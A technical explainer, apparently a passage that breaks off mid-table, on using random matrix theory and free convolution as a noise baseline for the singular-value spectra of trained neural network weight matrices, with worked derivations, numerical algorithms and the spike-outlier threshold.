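# Free convolution as a random baseline for the spectra of trained neural networks

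## Random matrices, spectra and the idea of a null model

Random matrix theory studies matrices whose entries are random numbers. Its best-known results concern eigenvalues. Very large random matrices of the same kind have almost the same distribution of eigenvalues, and a short formula describes it. Physicists took up the theory in the 1950s, when Eugene Wigner used random matrices in place of the ones that describe a heavy atomic nucleus, which are too complicated to work with directly. Free probability, which came three decades later, extends the theory to sums and products of several large matrices, and free convolution is its rule for sums.

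Researchers now apply both theories to artificial neural networks. A network's weights are random at the start of training, so random matrix theory describes its initial weight matrices well. After training, researchers compare the spectrum of a weight matrix with the spectrum expected of a random matrix of the same shape, and interpret the differences as traces of what the network learned.

### What a weight matrix does to its input

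A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W, adds a second list of numbers, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (Thamm, Staats and Rosenow, 2022) illustrates its main results on a small image classifier. This network takes in 3,072 pixel values, passes them through three layers of 512 units, and outputs ten scores, one for each class of picture. Its first weight matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 512, and the next two map 512 to 512. Training changes the entries of the weight matrices in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on its training examples.

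Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ. The columns of V, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of inputs, and the columns of U, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of outputs. S holds the singular values, which are never negative, along its diagonal. W multiplies the component of an input along each right singular vector by the matching singular value and points the result along the matching left singular vector. The sphere of all inputs of length one thus becomes an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its semi-axes. An input along a direction with singular value 3 comes out of the layer three times as long, while an input along a direction with a singular value close to zero shrinks to almost nothing.

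Throughout, W has p rows and q columns with p at least q, and its aspect ratio is A = p/q. A matrix with more columns than rows can be transposed, which swaps the left and right singular vectors but does not change the singular values. The first matrix of the classifier has A = 6 and the two after it have A = 1. The squared singular values of W are the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix WᵀW, so results about eigenvalues carry over to rectangular matrices.

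"Spectrum" here means the set of singular values of a rectangular matrix, or the set of eigenvalues of a symmetric one. A list of thousands of values is unreadable, so researchers plot a density curve, in which the area under the curve between two points is the fraction of values between them.

The other matrix of interest is the Hessian, the symmetric matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the network's weights. Each eigenvalue measures how sharply the loss curves as the weights move along the corresponding eigenvector.

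### Why the spectrum of a large random matrix is predictable

*Introduction to Random Matrices* (Livan, Novaes and Vivo, 2017) starts with a 6 by 6 matrix of random Gaussian numbers. Averaging it with its transpose gives a symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues are −2.49, −1.75, 0.33, 1.45, 2.38 and 3.43. A second draw would give six different, unpredictable eigenvalues. But the histogram of eigenvalues pooled from 50,000 such matrices, of size 8 by 8, is symmetric about zero, and nearly all of it lies between −4 and 4. For a very large matrix, the histogram from a single draw already follows a smooth curve.

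The reason is averaging. The shape of a spectrum follows from the average of its eigenvalues, the average of their squares, of their cubes and so on, and each of these is a sum of products of the matrix's entries. For example, the average squared eigenvalue of a symmetric N by N matrix is the sum of its N² squared entries, divided by N. When N is 1,000, about half a million independent random numbers enter that sum, and their fluctuations cancel much as heads and tails do over many coin throws. Higher powers involve longer products, but the fluctuations cancel in the same way.

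The eigenvalues of a random matrix are also more evenly spaced than points scattered independently on a line, because two eigenvalues are rarely very close together. For example, in a symmetric 2 by 2 matrix with x₁ and x₂ on the diagonal and x₃ off it, the gap between the eigenvalues is √((x₁ − x₂)² + 4x₃²). The gap is zero only if x₁ equals x₂ and x₃ is zero, and these conditions rarely hold together.

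Two formulas do most of the work in this field. The first is Wigner's semicircle law. If a symmetric N by N matrix has independent entries (apart from the symmetry) with mean zero and variance σ²/N, its eigenvalue density tends, as N grows, to

ρ(x) = √(4σ² − x²) / (2πσ²), for x between −2σ and 2σ,

and to zero outside. Dividing the variance by N keeps the edges in place as the matrix grows.

The second is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which Volodymyr Marchenko and Leonid Pastur proved in 1967 and which covers rectangular matrices. Let W be p by q with independent entries of mean zero and variance σ²/p. As both dimensions grow with A fixed, the singular values ν fill the interval between the edges

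ν₋ = σ(1 − 1/√A) and ν₊ = σ(1 + 1/√A),

with density

ρ(ν) = A √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ²ν).

For a square matrix, the edges are 0 and 2σ, and the curve is a quarter circle, squashed or stretched to suit σ. For the classifier's first layer, with A = 6, the edges are about 0.59σ and 1.41σ. The range is narrower because each column of a tall random matrix has many random entries, so the columns all have length close to σ and are nearly perpendicular to each other. The matrix therefore stretches every input by about the same factor.

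The Marchenko-Pastur law does not require Gaussian entries. Berlyand, Bourdais and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko-Pastur Distribution*, state it for independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and a finite fourth moment. Many networks are initialized with uniformly distributed weights, and Thamm and colleagues note that these give the same distribution of singular values as Gaussian ones. The law is exact only in the limit of infinite matrix size. In a finite matrix, the edges of the distribution blur slightly, and noise alone occasionally produces a value just beyond them.

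### Sums of matrices and free independence

A trained weight matrix is its random starting value plus the change that training made. In general, the spectra of these two parts do not determine the spectrum of their sum. Knutson and Tao's *Honeycombs and sums of Hermitian matrices* gives an example with two symmetric 2 by 2 matrices, one with eigenvalues 3 and 0 and the other with eigenvalues 4 and 0. Their sum can have eigenvalues 7 and 0, but it can also have eigenvalues 4 and 3.

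The eigenvalues of the sum depend on the angle between the eigenvector for 3 and the eigenvector for 4. If the two point the same way, the stretches add up and the result is 7 and 0. If they are perpendicular, each matrix acts where the other does nothing, and the result is 4 and 3. At 45 degrees it is 6 and 1. The total is always 7, and the larger eigenvalue never exceeds 3 + 4. In 1912, Hermann Weyl asked for the complete list of such constraints for matrices of any size. Alfred Horn later conjectured that the answer was a long set of inequalities, and mathematicians proved him right 36 years after that. The inequalities limit the sum to a range of possible spectra rather than a single one.

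For very large matrices, nearly all ways of placing one matrix's eigenvectors relative to the other's give the sum almost the same spectrum. Speicher (2009), in *Free Probability Theory*, describes the relation between the eigenvectors as concentrating on "typical or generic positions". Two large matrices in such a position are freely independent, or free, and their spectra determine the spectrum of their sum. Free additive convolution, written μ ⊞ ν, computes that spectrum.

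Free independence is easy to confuse with ordinary statistical independence. Suppose two large diagonal matrices have diagonal entries of +1 and −1, chosen by separate coin tosses. The matrices are statistically independent, but they share all their eigenvectors, the coordinate axes, so they are not in generic position relative to each other. Their sum has eigenvalues −2, 0 and 2, in proportions of about a quarter, a half and a quarter. Applying a random rotation to one of the matrices before adding leaves its own eigenvalues unchanged, but the eigenvalues of the sum then spread continuously between −2 and 2. Free convolution gives the correct spectrum of the sum only in the rotated case.

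Dan Voiculescu created free probability around 1985 to study certain infinite-dimensional algebras of operators in pure mathematics. Its link to random matrices came later, from a coincidence. The sum of many free variables tends to a semicircle, the same curve Wigner had found for the eigenvalues of random matrices, whereas the sum of many independent variables in ordinary probability tends to a bell curve. Voiculescu's survey lecture *Free Probability Theory* explains that the curves match because large Gaussian random matrices with independent entries become free of one another as they grow. *Limit laws for Random matrices and free products* (Voiculescu, 1991) gives the proof. Two large random matrices are asymptotically free if they are independent and if rotating one of them at random leaves its distribution unchanged. Later results, which Speicher surveys, drop the rotation condition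 when one matrix is a symmetric noise matrix with independent entries, Gaussian or not, and the eigenvalues of the other stay bounded.

A matrix of starting weights is thus free from any matrix chosen independently of it. (For rectangular matrices, both the left and the right singular vectors have to be in generic position.) This reasoning doesn't cover the change that training makes, because training computes each step from the current weights. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, build their theory around this dependence, which keeps the directions a network learns statistically coupled to its initial random matrix. How much this coupling harms the predictions of free convolution has to be measured.

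### The null model and its two inferences

A null model describes what the data would look like if nothing of interest were going on. Random matrices served as one in finance before anyone tried them on neural networks. In *Noise Dressing of Financial Correlation Matrices*, Laloux, Cizeau and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of daily price changes for 406 S&P 500 stocks over 1,309 days. If the stocks had moved independently, the eigenvalues would have followed the Marchenko–Pastur law. The largest eigenvalue was about 25 times the predicted upper edge, and its eigenvector had roughly equal weight on every stock, so it represented the market as a whole. The rest looked much more like noise. When they treated the law's variance parameter σ² as adjustable and lowered it from 1 to 0.74, the law fitted 94% of the eigenvalues, and they concluded that only the remaining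 6% appeared to carry information.

Thamm and colleagues apply the approach to neural networks and call random matrix theory a "zero information hypothesis". They reason that because the weights started out random, whatever no longer looks random was learned. In their classifier's second hidden layer, most of the trained singular values still follow a slightly modified Marchenko–Pastur curve, but a few large ones lie where the random starting matrix had none. They interpret the first group as leftover noise and the second as where the learned information is.

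The baseline can also include structure as well as noise. Berlyand and colleagues write a trained matrix as the sum of a random part and a structured part. If the two parts are free, free convolution predicts the spectrum of the whole. Because this baseline already allows for structure, a mismatch means more specifically that either the guess about one of the parts is wrong or the two are not free. They call the split a modelling device, and their results support that caution, since the fit varies widely within a single model. In a trained image model, the fitted noise curve covers 99.73% of one matrix's spectrum almost perfectly, but it covers only 73% of another's and fits badly.

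The argument contains two inferences that need separate tests. The first is that a network has learned structure if its spectrum differs from the baseline. The second is that it has learned no structure where the spectrum matches the baseline. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that applies the method to a network's internal activations, makes both inferences when it treats outliers as task-relevant directions and the bulk as noise-like.

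A departure from the random baseline is good evidence of learning only if nothing else in training moves the spectrum and the baseline is in the right place. Neither condition is guaranteed. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) interpret departures in language models as learned features, but they also found matrices altered by regularisation, a routine part of training that keeps weights small. They had to refit σ to each matrix to allow for this.

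Where the edge is placed can matter even more. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) examined 11 pretrained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and classed every singular value above a Marchenko–Pastur edge as signal. In the language model LLaMA-2-7B, one family of square matrices with 4,096 singular values each had an average of 1,519 above the edge, or 37%. For a square matrix, they estimate σ² as half the median squared singular value. On pure noise that median is only about 0.65σ², so the estimate is about a third of the true variance. With the usual formula for the edge, about 31% of the noise singular values would then count as signal, so most of the 1,519 could be there without any learning.

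Agreement with the null model is even weaker evidence that a network has learned nothing, and Thamm and colleagues themselves give a counterexample. A teacher network with random weights labels a set of inputs, and a student network of the same design is trained until it reproduces the teacher perfectly. An analysis of the student's weights finds only noise, even though it has learned the task completely, because what it learned was a set of random matrices. More generally, multiplying W by a rotation doesn't change its singular values, so training could rotate a layer's singular vectors far without changing the spectrum.

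The same doubt applies to ordinary networks. In lazy training, where the weights barely move from their starting values, the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur curve. According to Staats and colleagues, such networks generally perform worse than ones whose weights change substantially, but that does not mean they have learned nothing. The dispute is an old one in finance, where *Empirics versus RMT in financial cross-correlations* (2007) argues that the bulk of the stock-market spectrum also contains real information.

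Dewage and colleagues reached a similar view of language models by experiment. They deleted 186,273 randomly chosen singular values from below their edge in LLaMA-2-7B, and the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.8% to 32.9%, where guessing gives 25%. If their edge is too low, as the arithmetic above suggests, the deleted values were well inside the range of noise, which makes the loss more striking. The loss shows that the model was using those directions. It is less clear that the model had learned them, since the other layers may have adapted during training to random numbers that were there from the start.

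## Computing the spectrum of a sum of matrices

The baseline for a trained weight matrix is the spectrum of a sum of structure and noise. If the two parts are large and freely independent, this spectrum can be calculated from their separate spectra alone. The calculation turns each spectrum into a function of a complex number, combines the functions, and turns the result back into a density. Cortinovis and Ying (2023) note in *Computing Free Convolutions via Contour Integrals* that this can be done by hand only in a few very special cases. Two of those cases appear below because they show what free convolution does to a spectrum. The others have to be computed numerically.

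### The Stieltjes transform

For a symmetric N by N matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N, the Stieltjes transform is the average

G(z) = (1/N) Σ 1/(z − λᵢ),

where z is a complex number. For a smooth density ρ, the sum becomes the integral of ρ(x)/(z − x) over x. (Many authors call G the Cauchy transform and keep the name Stieltjes transform for −G.)

On the real line G blows up at every eigenvalue, so the calculation uses points slightly above it, z = x + iη with η small and positive. There, an eigenvalue λ contributes −η/((x − λ)² + η²) to the imaginary part of the sum. As x varies, this traces a bump centred on λ, with a width of about η and an area of π. Dividing by −π therefore gives the spectrum with every eigenvalue smeared over a distance η, and letting η shrink gives the density itself:

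ρ(x) = −(1/π) lim Im G(x + iη), as η → 0.

Far from the eigenvalues, G(z) = 1/z + m₁/z² + m₂/z³ + …, where m₁ is the average eigenvalue, m₂ the average square, and so on. G thus contains all the averages that determine the shape of the spectrum. For a matrix with eigenvalues +1 and −1 in equal number, it is simply

g(z) = ½ (1/(z − 1) + 1/(z + 1)) = z/(z² − 1).

### The R-transform

In ordinary probability, the logarithm of the Fourier transform turns the convolution of two distributions into addition. Voiculescu found the counterpart for free variables. Solve the equation G(z) = w for z, call the solution G⁻¹(w), and subtract 1/w:

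R(w) = G⁻¹(w) − 1/w.

For freely independent matrices with spectra μ and ν, the R-transforms add: R_{μ⊞ν}(w) = R_μ(w) + R_ν(w). The coefficients of the power series R(w) = κ₁ + κ₂w + κ₃w² + … are the free cumulants, so they also add term by term. The first, κ₁, is the mean of the spectrum, and κ₂ is its variance.

The semicircle law has the R-transform R(w) = σ²w, the simplest after that of a constant. Substituting w = G(z) into the definition gives z = σ²G + 1/G, a quadratic equation with the solution G = (z − √(z² − 4σ²))/(2σ²). Between −2σ and 2σ the square root is imaginary, and dividing the imaginary part of G by −π gives Wigner's formula. Two free semicircles with variances σ² and τ² add up to a semicircle with variance σ² + τ², just as two independent bell curves add up to a bell curve. When W is pure noise, the eigenvalues of WᵀW follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which has R(w) = σ²/(1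 − σ²w/A). This follows from a formula that Cortinovis and Ying give for unit variance.

### First example: two matrices with eigenvalues ±1

Let X and Y be the two large matrices from the earlier coin-toss example, each with half its eigenvalues equal to 1 and half equal to −1. When both are diagonal, ordinary convolution applies, and the only eigenvalues of X + Y are −2, 0 and 2.

Now suppose X and Y are free. Solving z/(z² − 1) = w for z gives G⁻¹(w) = (1 + √(1 + 4w²))/(2w), so each matrix has R(w) = (√(1 + 4w²) − 1)/(2w). Doubling this and adding 1/w back gives, for the sum,

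z = √(1 + 4w²)/w, and so G(z) = 1/√(z² − 4).

The density is 1/(π√(4 − x²)) on [−2, 2], the arcsine law. It has no peak at 0 and rises without limit towards ±2.

The spectrum has this shape because X and Y are both reflections. If the axes of two reflections of a plane meet at an angle α, the sum of the reflections has eigenvalues 2 cos α and −2 cos α. These eigenvalues follow the arcsine law when α is spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees. In the diagonal case, α is always 0 or 90 degrees.

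Both versions of the sum have mean 0 and variance 2, and they first differ in the average fourth power of the eigenvalues. For ordinary convolution, this average is (16 + 0 + 0 + 16)/4 = 8. For free convolution it is 6, since the even moments of the arcsine law are the central binomial coefficients 2, 6, 20 and so on, as *Three lectures on free probability* (2012) shows.

The missing 2 comes from the order of multiplication. The average fourth power is the average diagonal entry of (X + Y)⁴, which expands into 16 products. Eight of them contain each matrix an odd number of times and average to zero. Six, such as XXYY, reduce to the identity because X² = Y² = I, and they contribute 1 each. The last two, XYXY and YXYX, also equal the identity if X and Y commute, which brings the total to 8. If X and Y are free, these two contribute nothing and the total stays at 6. Mathematicians define free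 independence by this property. If the factors of a product come alternately from the two matrices (each factor may be a polynomial in its matrix) and every factor has an average eigenvalue of zero, then the average diagonal entry of the product must vanish as the matrices grow.

### Subordination

The R-transform is convenient for algebra but awkward for computing, because it requires the inverse of G, which rarely has a formula and is guaranteed to exist only near w = 0. For a spectrum inside [−r, r], *Lecture Notes on "Free Probability Theory"* (2019) proves that the inverse exists for |w| below 1/(6r). Finding a density requires G just above the bulk, where |G| is often larger than this bound. In the first example, the power series for R converges only for |w| < ½, but |G| on the bulk is 1/√(4 − x²), which is never less than ½, so the series does not converge at the values of G needed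 for the density.

A rearrangement avoids the inverse. Let g₁ and g₂ be the Stieltjes transforms of the two parts and G that of the sum. Adding the R-transforms gives G⁻¹(w) = g₁⁻¹(w) + R₂(w). Setting w = G(z) and solving for G(z) gives

G(z) = g₁(ω(z)), with ω(z) = z − R₂(G(z)).

The transform of the sum at z therefore equals the transform of the first part at another point, ω(z), a relation called subordination. Belinschi, Mai and Speicher (2013), in *Analytic subordination theory of operator-valued free additive convolution*, describe subordination as equivalent to the R-transform but better behaved analytically, since ω exists everywhere above the real line.

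If the second matrix is semicircular noise of variance s², then R₂(w) = s²w and ω(z) = z − s²G(z). As z approaches the real line at x, the imaginary part of ω approaches πs²ρ(x), where ρ is the density of the sum. Evaluating a Stieltjes transform at a height above the real line smears the spectrum by that height. The noise therefore smears the first matrix's spectrum most where the eigenvalues of the sum are densest.

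### The numerical algorithm

For two general spectra, write ω₁ and ω₂ for the points at which g₁ and g₂ equal G(z). The addition rule then becomes ω₁ + ω₂ = z + 1/G(z). With the shorthand h(u) = 1/g(u) − u, this splits into two equations that contain no inverse functions:

ω₂ = z + h₁(ω₁) and ω₁ = z + h₂(ω₂).

The algorithm applies them in turn.

1. Choose a point x and a small height η, such as 0.001, and set z = x + iη.
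2. Start from any ω₁ with a positive imaginary part.
3. Compute ω₂ from ω₁, then a new ω₁ from ω₂, and repeat until the values settle.
4. Compute G(z) = g₁(ω₁). The density at x is −Im G(z)/π.

Repeating this over a grid of points x traces the whole curve. The inputs can be formulas or measured spectra. For a measured spectrum, g₁ is the average of 1/(u − λᵢ) over the eigenvalues λᵢ.

Serban Belinschi and Hari Bercovici proved that the iteration converges to the right answer from every starting point in the upper half-plane, and *Subordination methods for free deconvolution* (Arizmendi, Tarrago and Vargas, 2017) builds on their result. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, however. A large η blurs the edges of the bulk, but a small one can slow the iteration badly. For the two ±1 matrices at x = 0, each pass multiplies the error by about 1 − 2η, so with η = 0.001 every further decimal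 digit takes more than a thousand passes. The iteration converges much faster for most pairs of spectra.

Cortinovis and Ying's method avoids the iteration. It recovers the R-transforms from integrals around closed curves in the complex plane, finds the edges of the new spectrum, and then computes the density between them. The error in the integrals falls exponentially with the number of evaluation points. However, the method assumes that the density of at least one part falls to zero like a square root at its edges, as the semicircle and most Marchenko–Pastur curves do.

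Free convolution describes infinitely large matrices, but it is a good approximation at modest sizes. Chhaibi, Daouda and Kahn (2021), in *Free Probability for predicting the performance of feed-forward fully connected neural networks*, report that random matrices of size 100 already behave as free. A good fit by eye is a weak check that two matrices are free. Fisher, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models*, added two 5,000 by 5,000 diagonal matrices of Gaussian numbers, with and without randomly rotating one of them. The rotated sum followed free convolution and the unrotated sum followed ordinary convolution, but the two curves looked much alike. The average fourth power of the eigenvalues is 10 under free convolution and 12 under ordinary convolution.

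### Second example: noise added to a ±1 matrix

Let the first matrix again have eigenvalues ±1 in equal number, and let the second be semicircular noise with variance s². The subordination equation is G = g(z − s²G) with g(u) = u/(u² − 1). Multiplying out gives a cubic equation for G:

s⁴G³ − 2s²zG² + (z² − 1 + s²)G − z = 0.

At the centre of the spectrum, z = 0, the equation factorises into G(s⁴G² + s² − 1) = 0. For s² below 1, all three roots are real, so the density at zero vanishes and the spectrum consists of two separate bumps. For s² above 1, two of the roots are imaginary, and the one with a negative imaginary part is G = −i√(s² − 1)/s². Dividing by −π gives the density at zero,

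ρ(0) = √(s² − 1)/(πs²).

The two bumps merge at s² = 1. There the cubic reduces near zero to G³ ≈ z, so the density rises from zero like the cube root of |x|, more steeply than the square root at an ordinary edge. *Density of the free additive convolution of multi-cut measures* (2022) derives both square-root and cube-root decay for a broad class of free convolutions.

The numerical method gives the same density as the formula. For s² = 2, x = 0 and η = 0.001, we only need to solve ω = z − 2g(ω), because the noise is semicircular. Starting from ω = 2i, successive iterations give 0.801i, 0.977i and 1.001i, after which the third decimal no longer changes. Then G = g(ω) = −0.500i, so the density is 0.5/π ≈ 0.159.

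A cubic has three roots at every z, and a program that solves it directly has to choose one. The right root approaches 1/z when z is large. *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2018) therefore starts high above the real line, where that root is easy to identify, and moves down in small steps, each time taking the root nearest to the last one. In principle, this method can jump to a wrong root where two roots meet. Chhaibi and colleagues replaced it with a version of Newton's method that provably stays on the right root and ran about ten times faster.

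The subordination equation also gives the edges of the bulk without the need to compute the density. It can be rearranged as z = ω + s²g(ω). Outside the bulk, both z and ω are real, and an edge occurs where dz/dω = 0. For the ±1 matrix, this condition is (ω² − 1)² = s²(ω² + 1). With s = 0.5, the right-hand bump runs from 0.37 to 1.76, and the left-hand bump is its mirror image. Simply widening each eigenvalue by the range of the noise gives the wrong edges, since a semicircle centered on the eigenvalue 1 would run from 0 to 2.

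### Singular values of rectangular matrices

Weight matrices are rarely symmetric, so the method has to work for singular values. For a square matrix W, it is enough to list each singular value with both a plus and a minus sign. This mirrored list gives the eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix that has W and Wᵀ as its off-diagonal blocks and zeros elsewhere. If two square matrices are free, the free convolution of their mirrored lists gives the mirrored list for their sum.

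The second example thus also describes a weight matrix. An orthogonal matrix has all its singular values equal to 1, and the mirrored spectrum of square noise is a semicircle. An orthogonal matrix plus noise with σ = 0.5 therefore has singular values between 0.37 and 1.76. Once σ reaches 1, the singular values extend down to zero, so the sum shrinks some inputs to almost nothing, even though the orthogonal matrix alone shrinks none.

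Mirroring isn't enough when p exceeds q, because the two blocks then differ in size. Florent Benaych-Georges defined a rectangular free convolution for this case. When one part is noise, Øyvind Ryan and Mérouane Debbah have a shorter recipe, which Arizmendi and colleagues restate. Let W = S + N, where S is the structured part and N has independent entries of variance σ²/p. Starting from the eigenvalues of SᵀS, remove a Marchenko–Pastur factor by the multiplicative convolution described below, run in reverse. Then add σ² to every eigenvalue and put the factor back. The intermediate result need not be a possible spectrum, but the final one always is. In terms of Stieltjes transforms, with g for SᵀS and G for WᵀW, the recipe is equivalent to

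G(z) = c · g(c²z − cσ²(1 − 1/A)), where c = 1 − σ²G(z)/A.

This is another fixed-point equation, whose only inputs are σ, A and the spectrum of the structured part. When S = 0, it reduces to the Marchenko–Pastur law. If ρ is the density of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, the density of the singular values of W at ν is 2νρ(ν²).

### Products and the deformed Marchenko–Pastur law

Free multiplicative convolution, written μ ⊠ ν, gives the spectrum of a product of free matrices whose eigenvalues are not negative. (For matrices B and C, the symmetric form of the product is B^½CB^½.) It uses another of Voiculescu's inventions, the S-transform. Let M(z) = zG(z) − 1, let M⁻¹ be its inverse function, and define

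S(w) = (1 + w)/(w M⁻¹(w)).

The S-transform of the product is then the product of the factors' S-transforms. The Marchenko–Pastur law with σ = 1 has the S-transform 1/(1 + w/A).

Pennington and colleagues used this rule to study networks before training. The derivative of a network's output with respect to its input is a product of one weight matrix and one diagonal matrix per layer, and its singular values show whether signals grow or fade as they pass through the network. For L square layers of Gaussian noise with σ = 1 and no nonlinear function, the S-transform of the product is (1 + w)^(−L), so the squared singular values have mean 1 and variance L. Chhaibi and colleagues extended the rule to layers of different widths. Across 200 randomly generated architectures, the 90th percentile of the spectrum they calculated before training had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.84 with accuracy after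 training, depending on the dataset.

For weight matrices, the main use of the product rule is a more general noise baseline. The Marchenko–Pastur law requires entries that are independent and have equal variance. Suppose instead that W is noise in which each row is an independent draw, but the entries within a row are correlated or differ in variance. If Σ/p is the covariance matrix of a row, and μ_Σ is the spectrum of Σ, the eigenvalues of WᵀW follow μ_Σ ⊠ MP, where MP is the Marchenko–Pastur law for σ = 1. The result is the deformed Marchenko–Pastur law. Ameli, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Estimation with Deformed Decompression*, give its fixed-point equation, which is due to Jack Silverstein. In the notation used here, it is

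G(z) = average over t of 1/(z − t(1 − 1/A + zG(z)/A)),

where t runs over the eigenvalues of Σ.

In one of their examples, three quarters of the eigenvalues of Σ are 2, the rest are 5.5, and A is 10. This could be a matrix of independent entries in which a quarter of the columns have larger variance than the rest. Solving for the edges gives two separate bumps of eigenvalues, from about 1.0 to 3.1 and from about 4.2 to 7.6. A plain Marchenko–Pastur curve with the same average variance ends at about 5.0. A researcher who used it would mistake most of the upper bump, a large share of all the eigenvalues, for structure, even though the entries are all independent noise.

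### Why the calculation is hard to reverse

Free deconvolution runs the calculation backwards. It starts with the spectrum of a trained matrix and removes the noise to recover the spectrum of what the network learned. The formula is a simple subtraction, R_signal = R_sum − R_noise, but the problem is ill-posed, which means that tiny errors in the input can cause enormous errors in the output.

Noise smears the spectrum, so very different signals look almost the same once it is added. Suppose the noise has variance 4 and the signal has variance 1. The fourth moment of the sum's spectrum (the average fourth power of its eigenvalues) is 49 if the signal's eigenvalues are ±1, and 50 if the signal's spectrum is a semicircle. This is the first moment that distinguishes the two cases, and it differs by only 2%.

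Arizmendi and colleagues' version of the subordination iteration directly recovers the signal's Stieltjes transform at heights above 2√2σ, where σ² is the variance of the noise. This gives the signal's spectrum smeared over a distance of 2√2σ, and the smearing has to be undone separately. Tarrago (2020), in *Spectral deconvolution of unitarily invariant matrix models*, reports that later work lowered the height to 2σ for semicircular noise. Smearing by 2σ weakens a ripple of wavelength 4σ in the density by a factor of about 23, and one of wavelength σ by a factor of about 290,000. Restoring the ripples means multiplying by the same factors, which also multiplies the errors. Tarrago concludes that the accuracy should in general be only logarithmic, so even a much larger matrix would sharpen the answer only slightly. Recovering the signal's spectrum from a product of matrices is even less stable.

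The noise level of a trained network is also unknown, which makes it harder to recover the signal's spectrum. A semicircle of variance 2 could be pure noise, or it could be noise of variance 1 plus a signal whose own spectrum is a semicircle of variance 1, and the spectrum alone is not enough to distinguish them. Ying (2025), in *Sparse free deconvolution under unknown noise level via eigenmatrix*, calls the problem ill-defined without prior information and therefore assumes that the signal has only a few distinct eigenvalues. *Blind free deconvolution over one-parameter sparse families via eigenmatrix* (2025) finds the problem difficult even with that assumption when neither spectrum is known.

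The forward calculation has none of these difficulties. Small errors in the assumed signal or noise lead to small errors in the predicted curve, so it is safer to guess the structured part, compute the spectrum it would produce, and compare that with the trained matrix's spectrum. However, several different guesses may fit equally well.

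## What a learned component should add to the spectrum

The simplest guess about the structured part of a trained weight matrix is that training changed the layer's behaviour in only a few directions. Write W = S + N, where N is p by q noise with entries of variance σ²/p, and

S = θ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + θᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each term is a spike of strength θᵢ, with unit vectors vᵢ on the input side and uᵢ on the output side. In a trained network, N would be the random starting weights and S the change that training made. The formulas below assume the u's and v's are unrelated to N. Training doesn't guarantee this, and the next section covers how much that matters.

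### When a spike produces an outlier

Adding a matrix of rank r changes the number of singular values above any given level by at most r. Adding five rank-one spikes to a matrix with 768 singular values therefore shifts the cumulative distribution by less than 1% at every point, which is too little to see in a density plot. The bulk looks unchanged, and a few spikes can be visible only as outliers.

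The symmetric case shows most simply when an outlier appears. Let B be a large symmetric noise matrix and add the spike θvvᵀ. An eigenvector x of the sum with eigenvalue λ satisfies Bx + θ(v·x)v = λx, so

x = θ(v·x)(λ − B)⁻¹v.

Taking the inner product with v and cancelling v·x leaves 1 = θ vᵀ(λ − B)⁻¹v. Because v is unrelated to B, it has about equal weight on all of B's eigenvectors, and the expression vᵀ(λ − B)⁻¹v is close to the plain average of 1/(λ − λᵢ) over B's eigenvalues. That average is the Stieltjes transform of the noise, so the condition for an outlier is

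G(λ) = 1/θ.

Above the bulk, G is positive and falls as λ increases, so it is largest at the upper edge. If 1/θ exceeds that maximum, G(λ) = 1/θ has no solution above the bulk and the spike produces no outlier. For semicircular noise, G equals 1/σ at the edge, so the spike produces an outlier only if θ exceeds σ. Substituting G = 1/θ into the semicircle's equation z = σ²G + 1/G gives the outlier's position, θ + σ²/θ. Cébron, Dahlqvist and Gabriel (2022) derive the same result from free probability in *Freeness of type B and conditional freeness for random matrices*.

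The threshold is named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who proved it for covariance matrices in 2005. Physicists had already found it in models of disordered magnets, according to *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026).

A threshold exists only because the density of the noise's singular values falls towards the edge of their spectrum, which keeps G finite there. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, give an example with no threshold, in which the noise is a random orthogonal matrix whose singular values all equal 1. Any spike, however weak, then produces an outlier. A spike of 0.1 moves one singular value up to about 1.05 and another down to about 0.95.

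For a rectangular matrix, the same argument has to hold on the input side and the output side at once. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi's condition is therefore a product of two averages,

φ(z) φ̃(z) = 1/θ².

Here φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − νᵢ²) over the q singular values νᵢ of the noise, and φ̃(z) is the same average after adding p − q zeros to the list. For noise that follows the Marchenko–Pastur law, the product equals √A/σ² at the upper edge. A spike thus produces an outlier only if

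θ² > σ²/√A,

and the outlier's squared singular value is

ν² = (θ² + σ²)(θ² + σ²/A)/θ².

The two brackets are approximately the squared lengths of Wv and Wᵀu. Wv = θu + Nv, where Nv is a random vector of length about σ and nearly perpendicular to u, so the squared length of Wv is about θ² + σ². The squared length of Wᵀu is about θ² + σ²/A, because the noise in it has only q entries instead of p. Without noise, both brackets would be θ² and the spike would appear at its true strength.

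The formula reaches its minimum over θ at the threshold, where it equals the square of the bulk's upper edge. As θ increases past the threshold, an outlier therefore separates from the bulk very slowly at first.

### A 3,072 by 768 layer

A weight matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, a common shape in small language models, has an aspect ratio of A = 4. If its noise entries have a standard deviation of 0.02, then σ² = 3,072 × 0.0004 ≈ 1.229, the bulk runs from about 0.554 to 1.663, and the detection threshold is θ ≈ 0.784.

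The table gives the outlier for several spike strengths. The last two columns hold the squared overlap, which is the squared cosine of the angle between an observed singular vector and the true one. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Spike strength θ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with v (768 entries) | Squared overlap with u (3,072 entries) |
|---|---|---|---|
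| 0.70 | 1.663 (no outlier) | 0 | 0 |
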